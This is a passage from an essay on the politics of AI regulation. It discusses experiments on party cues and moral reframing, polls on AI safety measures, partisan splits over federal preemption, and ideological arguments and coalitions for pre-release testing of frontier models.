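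The evidence about donors is thinner. In NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI*, Darrell West of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, said that "the AI folks" were putting a tremendous amount of money into the 2026 elections and that this obviously affected members of Congress. But donors also look for candidates who already agree with them. To show that money changes votes, a researcher would have to compare politicians before and after they received it, or compare them with similar politicians who did not.

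### When the party label outweighs the policy

In *Party Over Policy* (2003), the psychologist Geoffrey Cohen asked 79 college students, 48 of them strong liberals and 31 conservatives, to read an invented news report about a state welfare plan. Some read about a generous plan, which paid almost $800 a month to a family with one child and included full medical insurance, food stamps and a guaranteed job when the benefits ended. Others read about a stringent plan, which paid $250 a month for a year and a half and included partial medical insurance, but no food stamps or guaranteed job. Cohen also varied which party supported the plan. Half the students read that 95% of House Democrats and 10% of House Republicans supported it, and the other half read the reverse. They then rated the plan from 1 (extremely opposed) to 7 (extremely in favour).

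| Party supporting the plan | Plan | Liberal students | Conservative students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Democrats | Generous | 5.22 | 2.38 |
| Democrats | Stringent | 5.70 | 3.00 |
| Republicans | Generous | 3.75 | 6.13 |
| Republicans | Stringent | 2.55 | 4.86 |

Both groups supported whatever their own party supported, even though the students did have preferences about welfare. In a second experiment, with 54 liberals, those who saw no party label preferred the generous plan by 4.75 to 3.31. When told that Democrats backed the stringent plan and Republicans the generous one, liberals preferred the stringent plan by 5.00 to 3.20. In a third experiment, 31 conservatives showed the opposite shift, preferring the stringent plan without labels and the generous plan when Republicans backed it.

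The students did not think they had followed their party. In the first experiment, they rated the party's influence on their opinion at 3.25 out of 7, compared with 5.71 for the details of the plan. They had not read carelessly either, since conservatives who saw party labels reported reading as closely as those who did not. Cohen proposed that the label changes what people assume a policy will do and which moral values they think it involves, and he tested this explanation in a fourth experiment.

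Cohen tested small groups of students chosen for their strong views. The reports also quoted politicians, so some students may have found their own side's arguments convincing. To check this, he gave 29 liberals the generous plan with no quotations. Support averaged 5.20 without a label and 4.07 when the students read that Democrats opposed it. So the label had an effect by itself, though the drop was smaller than in the second experiment, where students also read the quotations and support fell from 4.75 to 3.20.

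These results are better evidence that party labels matter than of why they do. If students used the label as a substitute for knowledge, those who knew most about welfare should have relied on it least, but if they were defending their group, the most knowledgeable might have relied on it most. Cohen found no difference between more and less knowledgeable students, but 54 people are too few to rule out either explanation.

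Later studies suggest that the effect extends beyond students and beyond welfare. Ma and Miles (2025) randomly varied the parties' positions on an imaginary trade agreement, and support fell when people read that their own party opposed it or the other party supported it. Nemčok, Wass and Vesa found in *Partisan Influence on Policy Preferences in Retrenching the Welfare State* that Finnish voters' preferences shifted towards real welfare reforms when their own party started them. But NOMIS Foundation's *Policy over party* (2026) describes a study by Ryan McKay and a colleague in which clear information about a policy weakened the effect of party cues. Urging people to think harder did not measurably weaken it, which fits Cohen's finding that his students were already reading carefully.

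Cohen expected cues to matter most when people can interpret a policy in several ways, as they can with many AI bills. In the survey by Battiston and colleagues, only 24% of people in the comparison group knew that language models work by prediction. Someone who doesn't know what a model does will struggle to judge a bill about testing one. Asking what a trusted politician thinks is a sensible way to save time, provided the politician has read the bill.

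### When the remedy changes belief in the problem

*Solution Aversion* (Campbell and Kay, 2014) tested whether Republicans doubt climate science partly because they dislike the policies that usually come with it. Participants read a statement that global temperatures would rise by 3.2 degrees in the 21st century, and then considered a policy to address it. When the policy was a carbon tax or other regulation, 22% of Republicans believed that temperatures would rise at least that much. When the policy relied on the free market, such as new green technology, 55% did, according to Duke University's *Denying Problems When We Don't Like the Solutions* (2014). The type of policy made no difference to what Democrats believed.

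Liberals reacted similarly to a remedy they disliked. When the proposed answer to violent break-ins was looser gun laws, supporters of gun control were more likely to play down how often break-ins happen.

The samples ranged from 120 to 188 people. If half of the largest sample were Republicans, each of the two climate percentages would come from fewer than 50 people, so the 33-point difference is a rough estimate. The difference may also reflect distrust of the source, which can be reasonable, rather than a refusal to face an unwelcome fact. A Republican who sees a forecast next to a carbon tax may suspect that someone exaggerated the forecast to sell the tax.

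With AI, solution aversion would mean that a libertarian finds loss of control less likely after reading that the remedy is a new federal department than after reading that it is better cyberdefences. But people can dislike a remedy and still believe in the problem. Peter Thiel, for example, accepts that AI is dangerous but fears a world government more.

Solution aversion also makes the evidence on who wants to slow AI harder to interpret. *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) analysed a 2023 survey of 1,099 American adults. Politics, age, sex and other background factors together explained only 6–8% of the variation in support for slowing AI or banning advanced forms of it. Adding trust raised this to 20–28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%. Political orientation did not predict support for slowing AI. Conservatives were slightly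 more likely to support bans, but not after the analysis accounted for perceived risk.

People who fear AI more also tend to support regulating it more. Fear may make them want rules, but solution aversion could produce the same correlation, because people who dislike rules would tell pollsters that the risk is low. Bullock and colleagues say their data cannot establish causes.

People who said they trusted governments with AI were less likely to want a slowdown, because they tended to trust AI companies and the technology too. But among people with similar trust in the companies and the technology, those who trusted governments more tended to be more supportive of slowing AI. A campaigner who raised trust in institutions generally might therefore reduce demand for regulation.

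### Experiments on AI

Few experiments have tested party cues or solution aversion on AI policy. The closest is by Battiston and colleagues, who surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. They randomly assigned people to read either no statement or a fictitious political statement about AI and automation that was optimistic, pessimistic or balanced.

When given no statement, 64% of people wanted politicians to intervene. The pessimistic statement raised that share by 6.7 percentage points and the balanced one by 4.0, while the optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. People also moved towards the middle. The optimistic and pessimistic statements each had more effect on people who had started out with the opposite view of the technology. If people had been defending a side, they would have resisted the statement they disagreed with.

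So arguments about AI could still persuade people when they weren't tied to a party. The experiment cannot show what would happen with a party label attached, and it took place before the fights over preemption. Persuasion also did not lead to action. About 43% of participants said they would sign an online petition on the subject, but only around 3% did, and reading the optimistic or balanced statement made people about three points less willing to sign.

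*Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, an experiment registered for August to November 2026, tests the effect of identity more directly. Participants first say what they expect from AI. The researchers then prompt some of them to think about their economic identity and ask everyone to divide $100 among four organisations that deal with different effects of AI. If the prompt changes how people divide the money, opinions that look fixed depend partly on which identity people have in mind.

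Other recent work on party cues and AI is correlational. *What do people expect from Artificial Intelligence?* (2025) found that supporters of the German Greens and the American Democrats were more likely than other voters to want AI systems moderated, for example for safety and bias. The study interprets this as voters following their parties, but people who already care about bias may also choose those parties.

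### How politicians took sides

Bristow and colleagues describe ideological sorting as forcing opinions into mutually exclusive groups. In a sorted debate, someone's view on one question reveals their view on most others. Sorting also removes what they call "surprising validators", people whose support for a proposal carries weight because their group usually opposes it.

American politicians did not at first divide strongly along party lines over AI. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, surveyed 129 state legislative offices in late 2021 and early 2022 and studied AI laws in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois. They found broad support in both parties, even for some regulation that might have been controversial. Only about 2% of the legislators they contacted took part, so those who answered may have been unusually interested in AI.

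They attribute this to legislators having no party line to follow and being free to choose how to describe the problem. A sponsor could present an AI bill as a matter of insurance pricing, which the parties had rarely fought over, and avoid policing, which they had often fought over. Jacobson and colleagues call this "subsystem shopping". It became harder as AI became linked to issues the parties already fought over, lobbyists became better organised and legislators proposed stricter rules.

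Surveys of American local officials in 2022 and 2023, before and after ChatGPT's release, found that Republican support for AI regulation rose to a majority. Democrats supported regulation more strongly and consistently in both years. The Republican shift was in the opposite direction from the one that came later in Congress. Cues from party leaders are not an obvious explanation, since Republican leaders had no settled position on AI at the time. It seems more likely that officials saw a new technology and decided it needed rules.

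In 2024 all 24 members of a House task force on AI, 12 from each party, endorsed a report with 85 recommendations. By mid-2026 that agreement had largely disappeared. NOTUS classified the public positions of 256 members of Congress and found nearly 70% of Republicans generally positive about AI and nearly 60% of Democrats generally critical. Fewer than 15% in either party took the opposite view. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Democrat, said President Trump's hands-off approach had "really set things back in Congress". The timing is consistent with politicians taking cues from party leaders, but AI money and the industry's public friendship with Trump arrived in the same period and could also explain the split.

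The count depends partly on judgment. A dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" after the journalist asked members to check their classification, and several offices had complained that the word was too simple. Politicians choose such labels with voters and donors in mind, so the count reflects what they want to be known for as well as what they think.

Voters are less divided along party lines than politicians. University of Massachusetts researchers expected Republicans and Democrats to disagree about strict regulation of AI and found that they did not, according to Cobb County Courier's *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*. More specific remedies may divide people more. PsyPost's *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence* describes a study in which opinions about how to respond to AI, including whether to fund retraining, closely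 matched party affiliation.

### One testing law, two sponsors

Suppose a one-page bill would require companies to let federal scientists test every frontier model for 30 days before release. Researchers show the same page to randomly chosen groups of voters and change only the sponsor's name. The figures here are invented:

| Sponsor named | Republicans in favour | Democrats in favour |
|---|---|---|
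| None | 60% | 70% |
| Donald Trump | 75% | 50% |
| Bernie Sanders | 35% | 85% |

The parties differ by 10 points on the bill's text, but a poll that asked only about "the Sanders bill" would show a 50-point gap. Different values might explain the 10-point gap, but they cannot easily explain why Republican support for the same text falls from 75% to 35% when it is attributed to Sanders.

Voters may infer from a sponsor's name how officials would apply the law. A Democrat might like the tests but not want Trump's appointees to run them. The researchers could deal with this by naming the same independent agency in every version.

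The researchers would need further changes to separate the other explanations. To check for identity-protective reasoning, they could show everyone the same report of an AI escaping its test environment and ask how convincing it was. If the sponsor's name changed the answers, and changed them most among people with technical knowledge, voters would be doing more than taking a leader's advice. To check for solution aversion, they could remove the sponsor, replace federal testing with compulsory private insurance, and ask how likely a catastrophe is. To check for material interest, they could keep the text and the sponsor but have taxpayers pay for the tests instead of the companies.

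### Why defenders of states' rights backed preemption

Republicans often argue that Washington should leave decisions to the states. As solicitor general of Texas, Ted Cruz persuaded the Supreme Court in 2008 that a president could not order the state's courts to reconsider a death sentence. But in 2025, as a senator, he led the Senate effort for a moratorium on state AI laws. *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence* (Toscano and Stone, 2026) reports that Republican leaders tried and failed twice to add preemption to must-pass bills, and that Trump then signed an executive order on the issue.

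Values can explain some of this. The Constitution lets Congress regulate trade between states, and a model sold in all fifty plausibly falls under that power. Someone who supports preemption for this reason should also support it for other national products, but leave local matters, such as the siting of data centres, to the states. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee sponsored the amendment that removed the moratorium in July 2025 and later proposed a federal bill against "regulatory interstate chaos" (Institute for Family Studies, 2026). She may not have changed her mind in between, since she had said in 2025 that Congress should pass national protections before it blocked state ones.

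If Republicans follow elite cues, they should have rallied to preemption once Trump made his position plain, and some did. Semafor's *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury* described the party as "openly split" when the ban returned, whereas all but one Republican senator had voted to remove it in July. The change was smaller than that vote suggests, because Cruz himself voted for removal after a compromise collapsed. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida continued to oppose preemption, so Trump's cue did not unite the party.

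The White House told Republicans in Utah that it categorically opposed their AI safety bill, according to Politico's *Poll* (2026). That is not what we would expect if Republicans were protecting their group's identity, because they would then object to California's AI laws but tolerate similar laws in Republican states.

Solution aversion may help explain why supporters of preemption often play down the dangers of AI, but it does not explain why they wanted Congress to overrule the states, since they could have opposed each state's bill on its merits.

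Material interest could explain the 2025 moratorium, which would have removed state rules without replacing them with federal ones. The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in AI, sent Congress its own proposal shortly after Trump's order. Pressure from voters is a much less likely cause. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* (2025) reported strong opposition to the moratorium across the political spectrum in a May 2025 survey, though the group was campaigning against it.

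Many Democrats want national rules on guns and pollution, yet they defended California's right to write its own AI law. The simplest explanation for both parties' behaviour is that most politicians care more about how much regulation there is than about which level of government provides it. That is still a difference in values, though not the one politicians mention when they talk about states' rights. Cues and donations probably affected how many Republicans joined and when, but the public evidence does not show how much.

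### Explaining a belief does not refute it

The genetic fallacy is the mistake of judging a claim true or false because of where it came from. Each of the five explanations can lead people to make this mistake. A safety campaigner can dismiss a libertarian's doubts as solution aversion, and David Sacks can dismiss Anthropic's warnings as a bid for regulatory capture. Either may be right about the motive, but the motive doesn't affect how dangerous AI is.

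Motives matter when people have to take someone's word. If a company says that its unpublished tests found no danger, its financial interest is a good reason to ask for an independent test, but it is not evidence that the model is dangerous. When a claim can be checked, such as Sacks's claim that small firms will struggle to pay for compliance, checking it is more useful than asking about the speaker's investments.

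Elite cues also affect how much weight agreement deserves. If a million voters believe AI is harmless, or harmful, because one politician said so, their agreement adds no evidence beyond that politician's reasons.

Campbell and Kay's experiment illustrates the fallacy. Republicans were more than twice as likely to accept the warming forecast when it came with a remedy they liked. But the forecast was equally accurate in both cases, and only climate science could show whether it was right.

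## Recasting the argument for each audience

In Campbell and Kay's experiment, Republicans accepted a warming forecast more readily when it came with a remedy they liked. Campaigners can try for a similar effect by keeping the remedy and changing the reasons they give for it. Moral reframing does this by arguing for a policy from the audience's values instead of the speaker's. Feinberg and Willer (2019) treat it as a kind of framing, which uses a central idea or story line to give an issue its meaning.

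### What the experiments found

In studies published in 2015, the psychologists Matthew Feinberg and Robb Willer first tested whether people reframe arguments unprompted. They asked 93 liberals to write something that would persuade conservatives to support same-sex marriage, and entered those who succeeded in a draw for $50. Only 9% appealed to loyalty, authority or purity, which conservatives value more than liberals do, while 74% appealed to liberal values such as fairness. About a third attacked conservative morality. When conservatives tried to persuade liberals to support making English the official language, only 8% appealed to liberal values. Reframing "is not intuitive to people", Willer told Stanford News (2015).

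In four more experiments, each with 258 to 306 people, participants read one randomly chosen article and then rated a policy from 1 to 5.

| Policy | Audience | Reframed article | Compared with | Gain in support |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Affordable Care Act | Conservatives | Uninsured people spread disease | Health care is a right | 0.38 |
| High military spending | Liberals | The military helps poor people rise | The military unites the nation | 0.52 |
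| Same-sex marriage | Conservatives | Gay couples are patriotic Americans | All citizens deserve equal treatment | 0.58 |
| English as official language | Liberals | It protects immigrants from discrimination | An article about neckties | 0.42 |

These gains were about half a point, measured minutes after reading. The "conservatives" were also fairly moderate. The estimates describe someone one standard deviation to the right of the average participant, and because the participants leaned left, that person scored just under 5 on a scale where 4 is moderate and 7 is very conservative. Among liberals, those who read the patriotic case for same-sex marriage supported it less than those who read the case based on equality.

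Later work suggests that conservatives may not need a special message. Jansson and Strimling (2025), in *Susceptibility to Moral Arguments Among Liberals and Conservatives*, asked 375 Americans about nine issues twice, roughly a week apart, on a scale from −100 to 100. Before answering the second time, some people read a short argument on each issue. Their average opinions moved as follows:

| Arguments read | Conservatives | Liberals |
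|---|---|---|
| None | −3.5 | −3.3 |
| Loyalty, authority or purity | +4.5 | −5.5 |
| Care or fairness | +5.7 | +5.6 |

Arguments from care and fairness worked on both groups, so a campaigner with one message for everybody should probably use those. The effects were again small. *Morally Reframed Arguments Can Affect Support for Political Candidates*, about the 2016 presidential election, also found mixed results. In its second study, most of the predicted differences between liberals and conservatives were not statistically significant.

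*Conservatism predicts aversion to consequential Artificial Intelligence* reports the closest test on AI, and the result is discouraging. In an experiment with messages in favour of using AI in health care, appealing to different moral values changed liberals' support but not conservatives'. These messages were meant to make people more comfortable with AI, and a warning might work differently.

### Message tests on AI risk

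Campaign groups have run most of the tests of messages about AI risk. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages drawn from a set of 18. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and those about existential risk came last. Warnings about weapons of mass destruction appealed mainly to Trump voters and the oldest people. Two of the paper's four writers work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risk, and another works for the campaign agency Blue State.

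This method ranks messages against each other but doesn't show that any of them changes people's minds. People also predict their own actions badly. Battiston and colleagues found that few of those who promised to sign a petition did so. The winning theme may have a further problem, because participants in Trippenbach and colleagues' focus groups worried about their jobs but rarely thought of politics as the answer.

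Arguments about existential risk were more persuasive in the summer of 2026, once campaigners had an example to cite. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes two rounds of focus groups in which people turned a dial to show their reactions as they listened. In July the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing and conservatives did not. In August the script described the Hugging Face attack instead, and Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", but gives no figures and names no sponsor. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, so the attack may not explain the whole effect, but it is plausible that people trust an event more than a prediction from someone who sells AI.

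Both groups supported specific measures, including government testing, even when they doubted that AI could cause a catastrophe. Conservatives preferred these measures to "more regulation" in general. Engagious also tested an optimistic script arguing against safety rules and found its arguments weak, though real opponents would presumably write a better one.

The way a pollster poses the choice can matter more than the moral language. The AI Policy Institute ran its own poll of 1,007 likely voters for *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), which asked about oversight in eight ways and found support between 59% and 78%. Two questions proposed a ban on a local data centre in the same words, but 57% supported it when the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules, and only 38% did when the alternative came with safeguards.

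Mandatory safety testing before release had 72% support in each party. Testing for national security had 65% support among Republicans and 56% among Democrats. This is weak evidence that a security frame wins Republicans and loses Democrats, because Republican support was also lower than for plain safety testing, and with only about 340 Republicans in the sample, the gap between the parties could be chance. The questions also differed in substance. The security question described tests that AI Policy Institute (2026) said "the federal government" was already arranging with companies, so some Democrats may have been thinking of Trump.

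Toscano and Stone showed people quotations about AI without saying who had written them. Sixty per cent agreed with Pope Leo that AI's builders should cultivate moral discernment, 44% with Josh Hawley that AI works against the working man, and 32% with Marc Andreessen that developing AI is a moral obligation. Their employer, the Institute for Family Studies, opposes preemption. The Pope's lead may not reflect the appeal of religious values, since few people would refuse what he was asking for.

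In *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, the economists Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025) report a preregistered experiment with 2,142 participants that compared messengers as well as messages. Describing AI's environmental harm raised support for regulating it, and the messenger hardly mattered. But party labels mattered a great deal in Geoffrey Cohen's welfare experiments, so a messenger may matter mainly when the audience sees a party behind the message.

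People may find an argument convincing without changing what they want. In a 2025 survey of 1,202 adults by the University of Maryland's Program for Public Consultation, between 59% and 69% found the arguments against government tests of AI programs convincing, yet the public remained more wary of unconstrained AI than of regulation. Effects outside surveys may be even smaller. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (2026) bases its finding on a field experiment.

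### A pitch to Republican policymakers

AE Studio, a software company that does alignment research, spent several months before the 2024 election talking to Republican lawmakers, congressional staff and think-tank researchers. Its essay *Making a conservative case for alignment* describes the approach. The company's staff first explained the technical basics, such as how models improve with more computing power and how little anyone knows about what happens inside them, and gave examples of weak security at the laboratories and of Chinese theft. They held back policy proposals until their listeners understood the danger. The listeners then began to suggest remedies themselves, such as more money for the government's AI safety institute. When they asked how to solve alignment, AE Studio proposed a research programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project.

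The essay credits its "hints of progress" to two themes, the competitive need to get alignment right and the exponential pace of AI. These are the impressions of the people who made the pitch, who had no control group and do not report how many meetings they held or whether anyone voted differently afterwards. They also had an interest in the outcome, because the company does the kind of research it wanted the government to fund, as a footnote acknowledges. Trippenbach and colleagues think exponential growth is a poor theme because people underestimate it. Both could be right, since a long meeting leaves time to explain exponential growth and a one-line message does not.

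Recasting the argument for conservatives changed the policy as well as the wording. The essay's conservative approach does not require slowing AI down, and it favors research funding over "restrictive regulations". The essay predicts that Republicans will reject any safety measure that makes AI less capable, so it expresses hope for techniques that make AI both safer and more capable. Someone who thinks AI development has to stop would find a different policy here.

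### Geoffrey Miller at the National Conservatism Conference

Geoffrey Miller, a psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued for the same policy but gave different reasons. In September 2025 he told the National Conservatism Conference in Washington that superintelligence would ruin education, work, marriage, religion and humanity's chances of survival. People often dismiss extinction as speculative, so he spent most of the talk on what would happen if humanity survived.

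Miller began each part with something his audience already cared about. He said AI tutors would teach children the values of Bay Area programmers. He warned that AI workers would cross the country's "digital borders" and take every job, and that husbands and wives would no longer depend on each other's work. Joe Allen later used a similar border image in Dallas. Miller also said that people would prefer artificial partners to real ones, and that developers were building a "sand-god" that could offer no real love or salvation. He wanted a worldwide shutdown of superintelligence development, enforced by treaties and stigma, and called for people to treat the developers as "traitors to our nation, apostates to our faith".

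Miller judged the talk a success because of the questions and the interest from conservative media, the same kind of evidence AE Studio had. Readers of LessWrong, a forum popular with alignment researchers, learned of the talk mostly from an article in The Verge, and some disliked it. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum, said he liked some of Miller's work but thought Miller had broken the norms of reasonable discourse too often, especially on Twitter, to be a member of the community "in good standing".

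Miller replied to his critics that people who prided themselves on open-mindedness were judging a talk they had neither read nor seen. One of his defenders pointed out that Habryka had given no example of a broken norm in the discussion, and suspected that such norms can serve to exclude outsiders. Another reader thought stigma might work but objected to the partisanship. Miller had said that AI should not become a partisan issue, yet he blamed it on liberals. Some of them might then support whatever conservatives hated.

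The two men were partly defending different activities. People on a forum need to argue calmly to find out what is true, while campaigners need to get people to care. But Miller's talk did not address a practical drawback of stigma. Employees of AI companies gave some of the most influential warnings of 2026, and people who expect to be called traitors have less reason to speak up.

### Five arguments for outside testing

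Suppose a bill would require every developer of a frontier model to let outside experts test, before release, whether the model helps people build weapons of mass destruction and whether it evades human control. Each camp has its own reasons to support the bill but would want to amend it.

A libertarian can start from consent. The people a dangerous model might kill never agreed to the risk. A lawsuit would come too late for them, and the company could not pay for a million deaths, so it owes them evidence of safety first. This reasoning covers only harms too large for anyone to compensate, so a libertarian would keep tests for bias or job losses out of the bill, and would want it to include competing private testers and an expiry date. Private testers might lose the bill some support, because Lundgren and Tallberg found that people on average preferred government authority to private authority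 whatever the AI was used for.

Conservatives have a duty to hand on what they inherited. A parent would not leave a child with a stranger just because the stranger's employer vouched for him, and a nation should not entrust its schools and defences to systems that only their makers have examined. Conservatives would therefore add tests of how chatbots treat children. They would want the results sent to officials whom voters can remove, and would let states set stricter rules.

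The liberal case is that the law should require safety tests before AI models are released, as it does for drugs, because the people at risk cannot inspect the product themselves. Patients cannot check the model their doctor relies on any more than they can check a drug for poison. A liberal would also want the tests to cover discrimination, the results to be published, and people to keep the right to sue a company even if its model had passed.

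Socialists would ask who gains from an early release. Shareholders collect the profits while workers and the public bear much of the risk, so a company that tests its own models has a strong incentive to pass them. Socialists would give the testing to a public laboratory, charge the companies for it and put union representatives on the laboratory's board. Some would also extend the law from safety to ownership by refusing to approve a model that replaced workers until its owners agreed to share the proceeds.

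For degrowth advocates, the best time to refuse a technology is before everyone depends on it. Withdrawing a model becomes very hard once schools and hospitals run on it, so society should examine it first. But the examiners would also have to ask whether the model met a need that justified its electricity and minerals, and a perfectly safe model for targeting advertisements might fail that test. Degrowth advocates would change the bill more than any other camp, because they would have the examiners decide what is worth making.

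A campaigner can honestly use all five arguments for the original bill, but cannot honestly promise private testers to libertarians and a public laboratory to socialists. Most voters may not need a tailored argument, since 72% of each party already supported mandatory testing in the AI Policy Institute poll. Tailoring the argument probably matters more with legislators and activists, who care about the amendments.

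An essay on the Effective Altruism Forum tries something similar for AI welfare, the idea that AI systems might have interests that matter morally. For each of eleven ideologies, it states the core values and uses them to argue for protecting AI. Republicans in the philosophical sense, who oppose arbitrary power, would limit people's freedom to delete a system that had interests of its own. Some Marxists might see such a system as exploited labour, though the essay acknowledges that others deny AI could ever be conscious. The essay covers anarchism and technocracy but not conservatism or free-market libertarianism, two of the most influential views in American AI policy.

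### Translating a reason and inventing one

In 1997 the philosopher John Rawls described an honest form of this practice, which he called conjecture. A speaker argues from what she takes to be other people's basic beliefs, tells them that she does not share those beliefs, and tries to show that the beliefs support the policy. This is translation, because the reason was already available to the audience. She would be inventing a reason if she made up a fact or pretended to hold a value.

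Miller's talk shows how hard the line can be to see. A reader asked whether he really opposed atheism and genetic engineering, and said it would be "a bit disrespectful and manipulative" to sound as if he did when he didn't. Miller answered that he had been an atheist for decades and was now agnostic, and that he had no objection to modest genetic selection. He did oppose replacing humanity with machines, which he thought much of transhumanism had come to favour. He is also a conservative and a parent, as he told the audience, so most of the talk was sincere. But when he spoke of apostates to "our faith", he claimed a belief he does not hold, and he would have met Rawls's standard by saying "your faith" instead.

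In its essay, AE Studio warns against "feigning allegiance" and asks for more genuine conservatives to make the case. They may be hard to find among effective altruists and alignment researchers, since fewer than 2% of those in the company's survey described themselves as conservative.

Factual claims need the same care. Miller told the conference that the more people know about AI, the more likely they think doom is. A reader objected that many of the people who know the most are building it, and Miller narrowed the claim to people who know about AI risk and safety. Even the narrower claim proves little, because people who are already afraid are more likely to study the risks.

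Message tests can make this problem worse. ITIF's *Polling as Propaganda* (2026) accuses Blue Rose Research, a polling firm that works for Democrats, of testing a false claim about job losses and measuring how far it moved voters towards Democratic candidates. Forecasts of job losses vary too widely to call the claim false with confidence, but ITIF is right to criticize the method, because a false claim can do as well as a true one in a test of persuasion.

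A true message can mislead as well. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children to build demand for measures against AI risk in general. This is fair if those measures help workers and children. A parent who joined a campaign because she worried about chatbots would have reason to feel used if it pushed only for testing AI models for bioweapons risks.

A true and effective argument can still do harm. Feinberg and Willer's purity article won support for health insurance by describing uninsured Americans as unclean and diseased. In a follow-up, most liberals recognised that a reframed article would persuade conservatives better, but a fifth of those who did said they would not use it.

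### Frames that work against the goal

Competition with China is the most tempting frame to use with Republicans and the riskiest. In an essay, AE Studio argued that an American AI nobody could control would threaten the country as much as a Chinese one. A listener can accept that and still conclude that America should hurry. One reader of the essay replied with a dialogue about a game of chicken, in which one driver keeps making his car faster and insists he will have time to turn.

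Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts how officials in the Biden administration came to believe that human-level AI was near, that it would arrive suddenly and that the first country to build it would gain lasting dominance. Safety researchers use the same ideas to argue for caution, but the ideas became a reason to race when combined with the rivalry with China.

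The frame may also be unnecessary. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (2026) found that most voters preferred stricter rules even if America might lose its lead, and that more Republicans agreed than disagreed, though Politico's September poll found the public more evenly split. GovAI's *AI policy and U.S.-China relations* describes an earlier American experiment in which most messages about an arms race had little effect. The exception was a message about the dangers of such a race, which led to a 27% drop in agreement that the United States should invest more in military AI.

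A patriotic argument can also support an agreement instead of a race. Another reader of AE Studio's essay pointed out that Ronald Reagan negotiated arms control with the Soviet Union. This reader advised campaigners to show that a deal serves American interests and that inspectors can verify it. Some of the conservative men in Engagious' groups feared that China would not restrain itself, and most of these men supported a binding international agreement.

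Campaigners should also expect every audience to hear what they tell the others. Miller's talk reached LessWrong through a reporter within days, and AE Studio published its own pitch. A campaign can still give each audience different reasons for the same bill, provided the reasons don't contradict each other. A libertarian who read the socialist argument for testing would learn that socialists want more than the bill contains. But if a campaign told Republicans that testing would speed up American AI and told degrowth supporters that it would shrink the industry, each group would learn that the campaign had promised the other the opposite.

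## Coalitions between camps that disagree

A campaign can try to build a coalition of people who disagree by giving each audience its own reasons to support the same bill. At the US federal level, such coalitions have so far been better at blocking AI policies than at passing them.

### How people cooperate without agreeing

Two neighbours can support a speed limit outside a school even if one wants to prevent deaths and the other thinks drivers have no right to endanger children. In *Incompletely Theorized Agreements* (1995), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein observed that people in legal disputes often agree on a result, and on a fairly narrow reason for it, without sharing any fundamental principle. When they can't agree on an abstraction, they move to something more specific. His *Incompletely Theorized Agreements in Constitutional Law* (2007) added that people can also agree on an abstract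 formula, such as freedom of speech, while disagreeing about what it requires in a particular case.

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, apply the idea to scholars who work on AI's present harms and those who worry about its long-term dangers. They recommend such agreements when a dispute is unlikely to end soon and the two sides share an urgent practical problem. Their best historical example is the group of technical and social scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s. The group stuck to a few concrete goals, built links with American officials and Soviet scientists, and helped prepare the way for the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972. Nanotechnology researchers, by contrast, quarreled bitterly in public in 2003, which left the field with a crude public image and less influence on policy.

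The treaty had other causes, including the cost of an arms race in missile defence, so the example does not show how much the scientists' unity achieved. Stix and Maas also chose an easy case, since both groups of scholars want public rules for AI. A libertarian and a socialist may have to cooperate even though each thinks the other's long-term programme is dangerous.

The economist Bruce Yandle described a more cynical kind of alliance in a 1983 article about "bootleggers and Baptists". Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol on Sundays because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold it illegally, benefited because the laws closed their legal competitors for a day. The Baptists supplied a respectable argument and the bootleggers had a financial reason to help, though the two groups never had to meet. In June 2023 Marc Andreessen applied the comparison to AI. He compared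 sincere safety campaigners to the Baptists, and company leaders who wanted rules to protect them from competitors to the bootleggers, and he expected the bootleggers to win. Bootleggers often have an advantage, because a company with money at stake will keep following the details of a law after most moral campaigners have moved on.

Other coalitions share one demand and break up when they win it. Britain's Anti-Corn Law League opposed tariffs on imported grain. Manufacturers wanted freer trade and many workers wanted cheaper bread. The League dissolved after Parliament voted to repeal the tariffs in 1846, though it revived briefly in 1852 when a new government seemed likely to restore them. In 1847 John Bright, a mill owner and one of the League's leaders, opposed a law limiting the factory workday of women and young people to ten hours, which put him at odds with workers who had also wanted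 the tariffs repealed.

### The camps and four demands

"Split" in this table means that prominent members of a camp have taken different positions.

| Camp | Outside testing | Ban on superintelligence | Halt to data centres | Federal preemption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarians | Split: Ball wants private verifiers, others prefer voluntary tests | Mostly against, though Soares defends a shutdown on libertarian grounds | Against | Split: Thierer for, Paul against |
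| Technology right | Mostly against compulsory tests | Against | Against | For |
| Conservatives | Split: Hawley for, Johnson prefers a voluntary system | Split: Bannon for, Vance against slowing down | Split: populists want limits, most elected Republicans do not | Split: Cruz for, DeSantis against |
| Liberals | For | Split: Torres supports a moratorium, most prefer audits | Split, even among abundance liberals | Mostly against; Trahan accepts a limited version |
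| Socialists and labour | For | Split: Sanders for, Bastani welcomes full automation | Split: Sanders for, many construction unions against | Against |
| Degrowth | For, but as a minimum | No common position; many prefer narrow tools | For a halt or a cap | Probably against, because it weakens local control |
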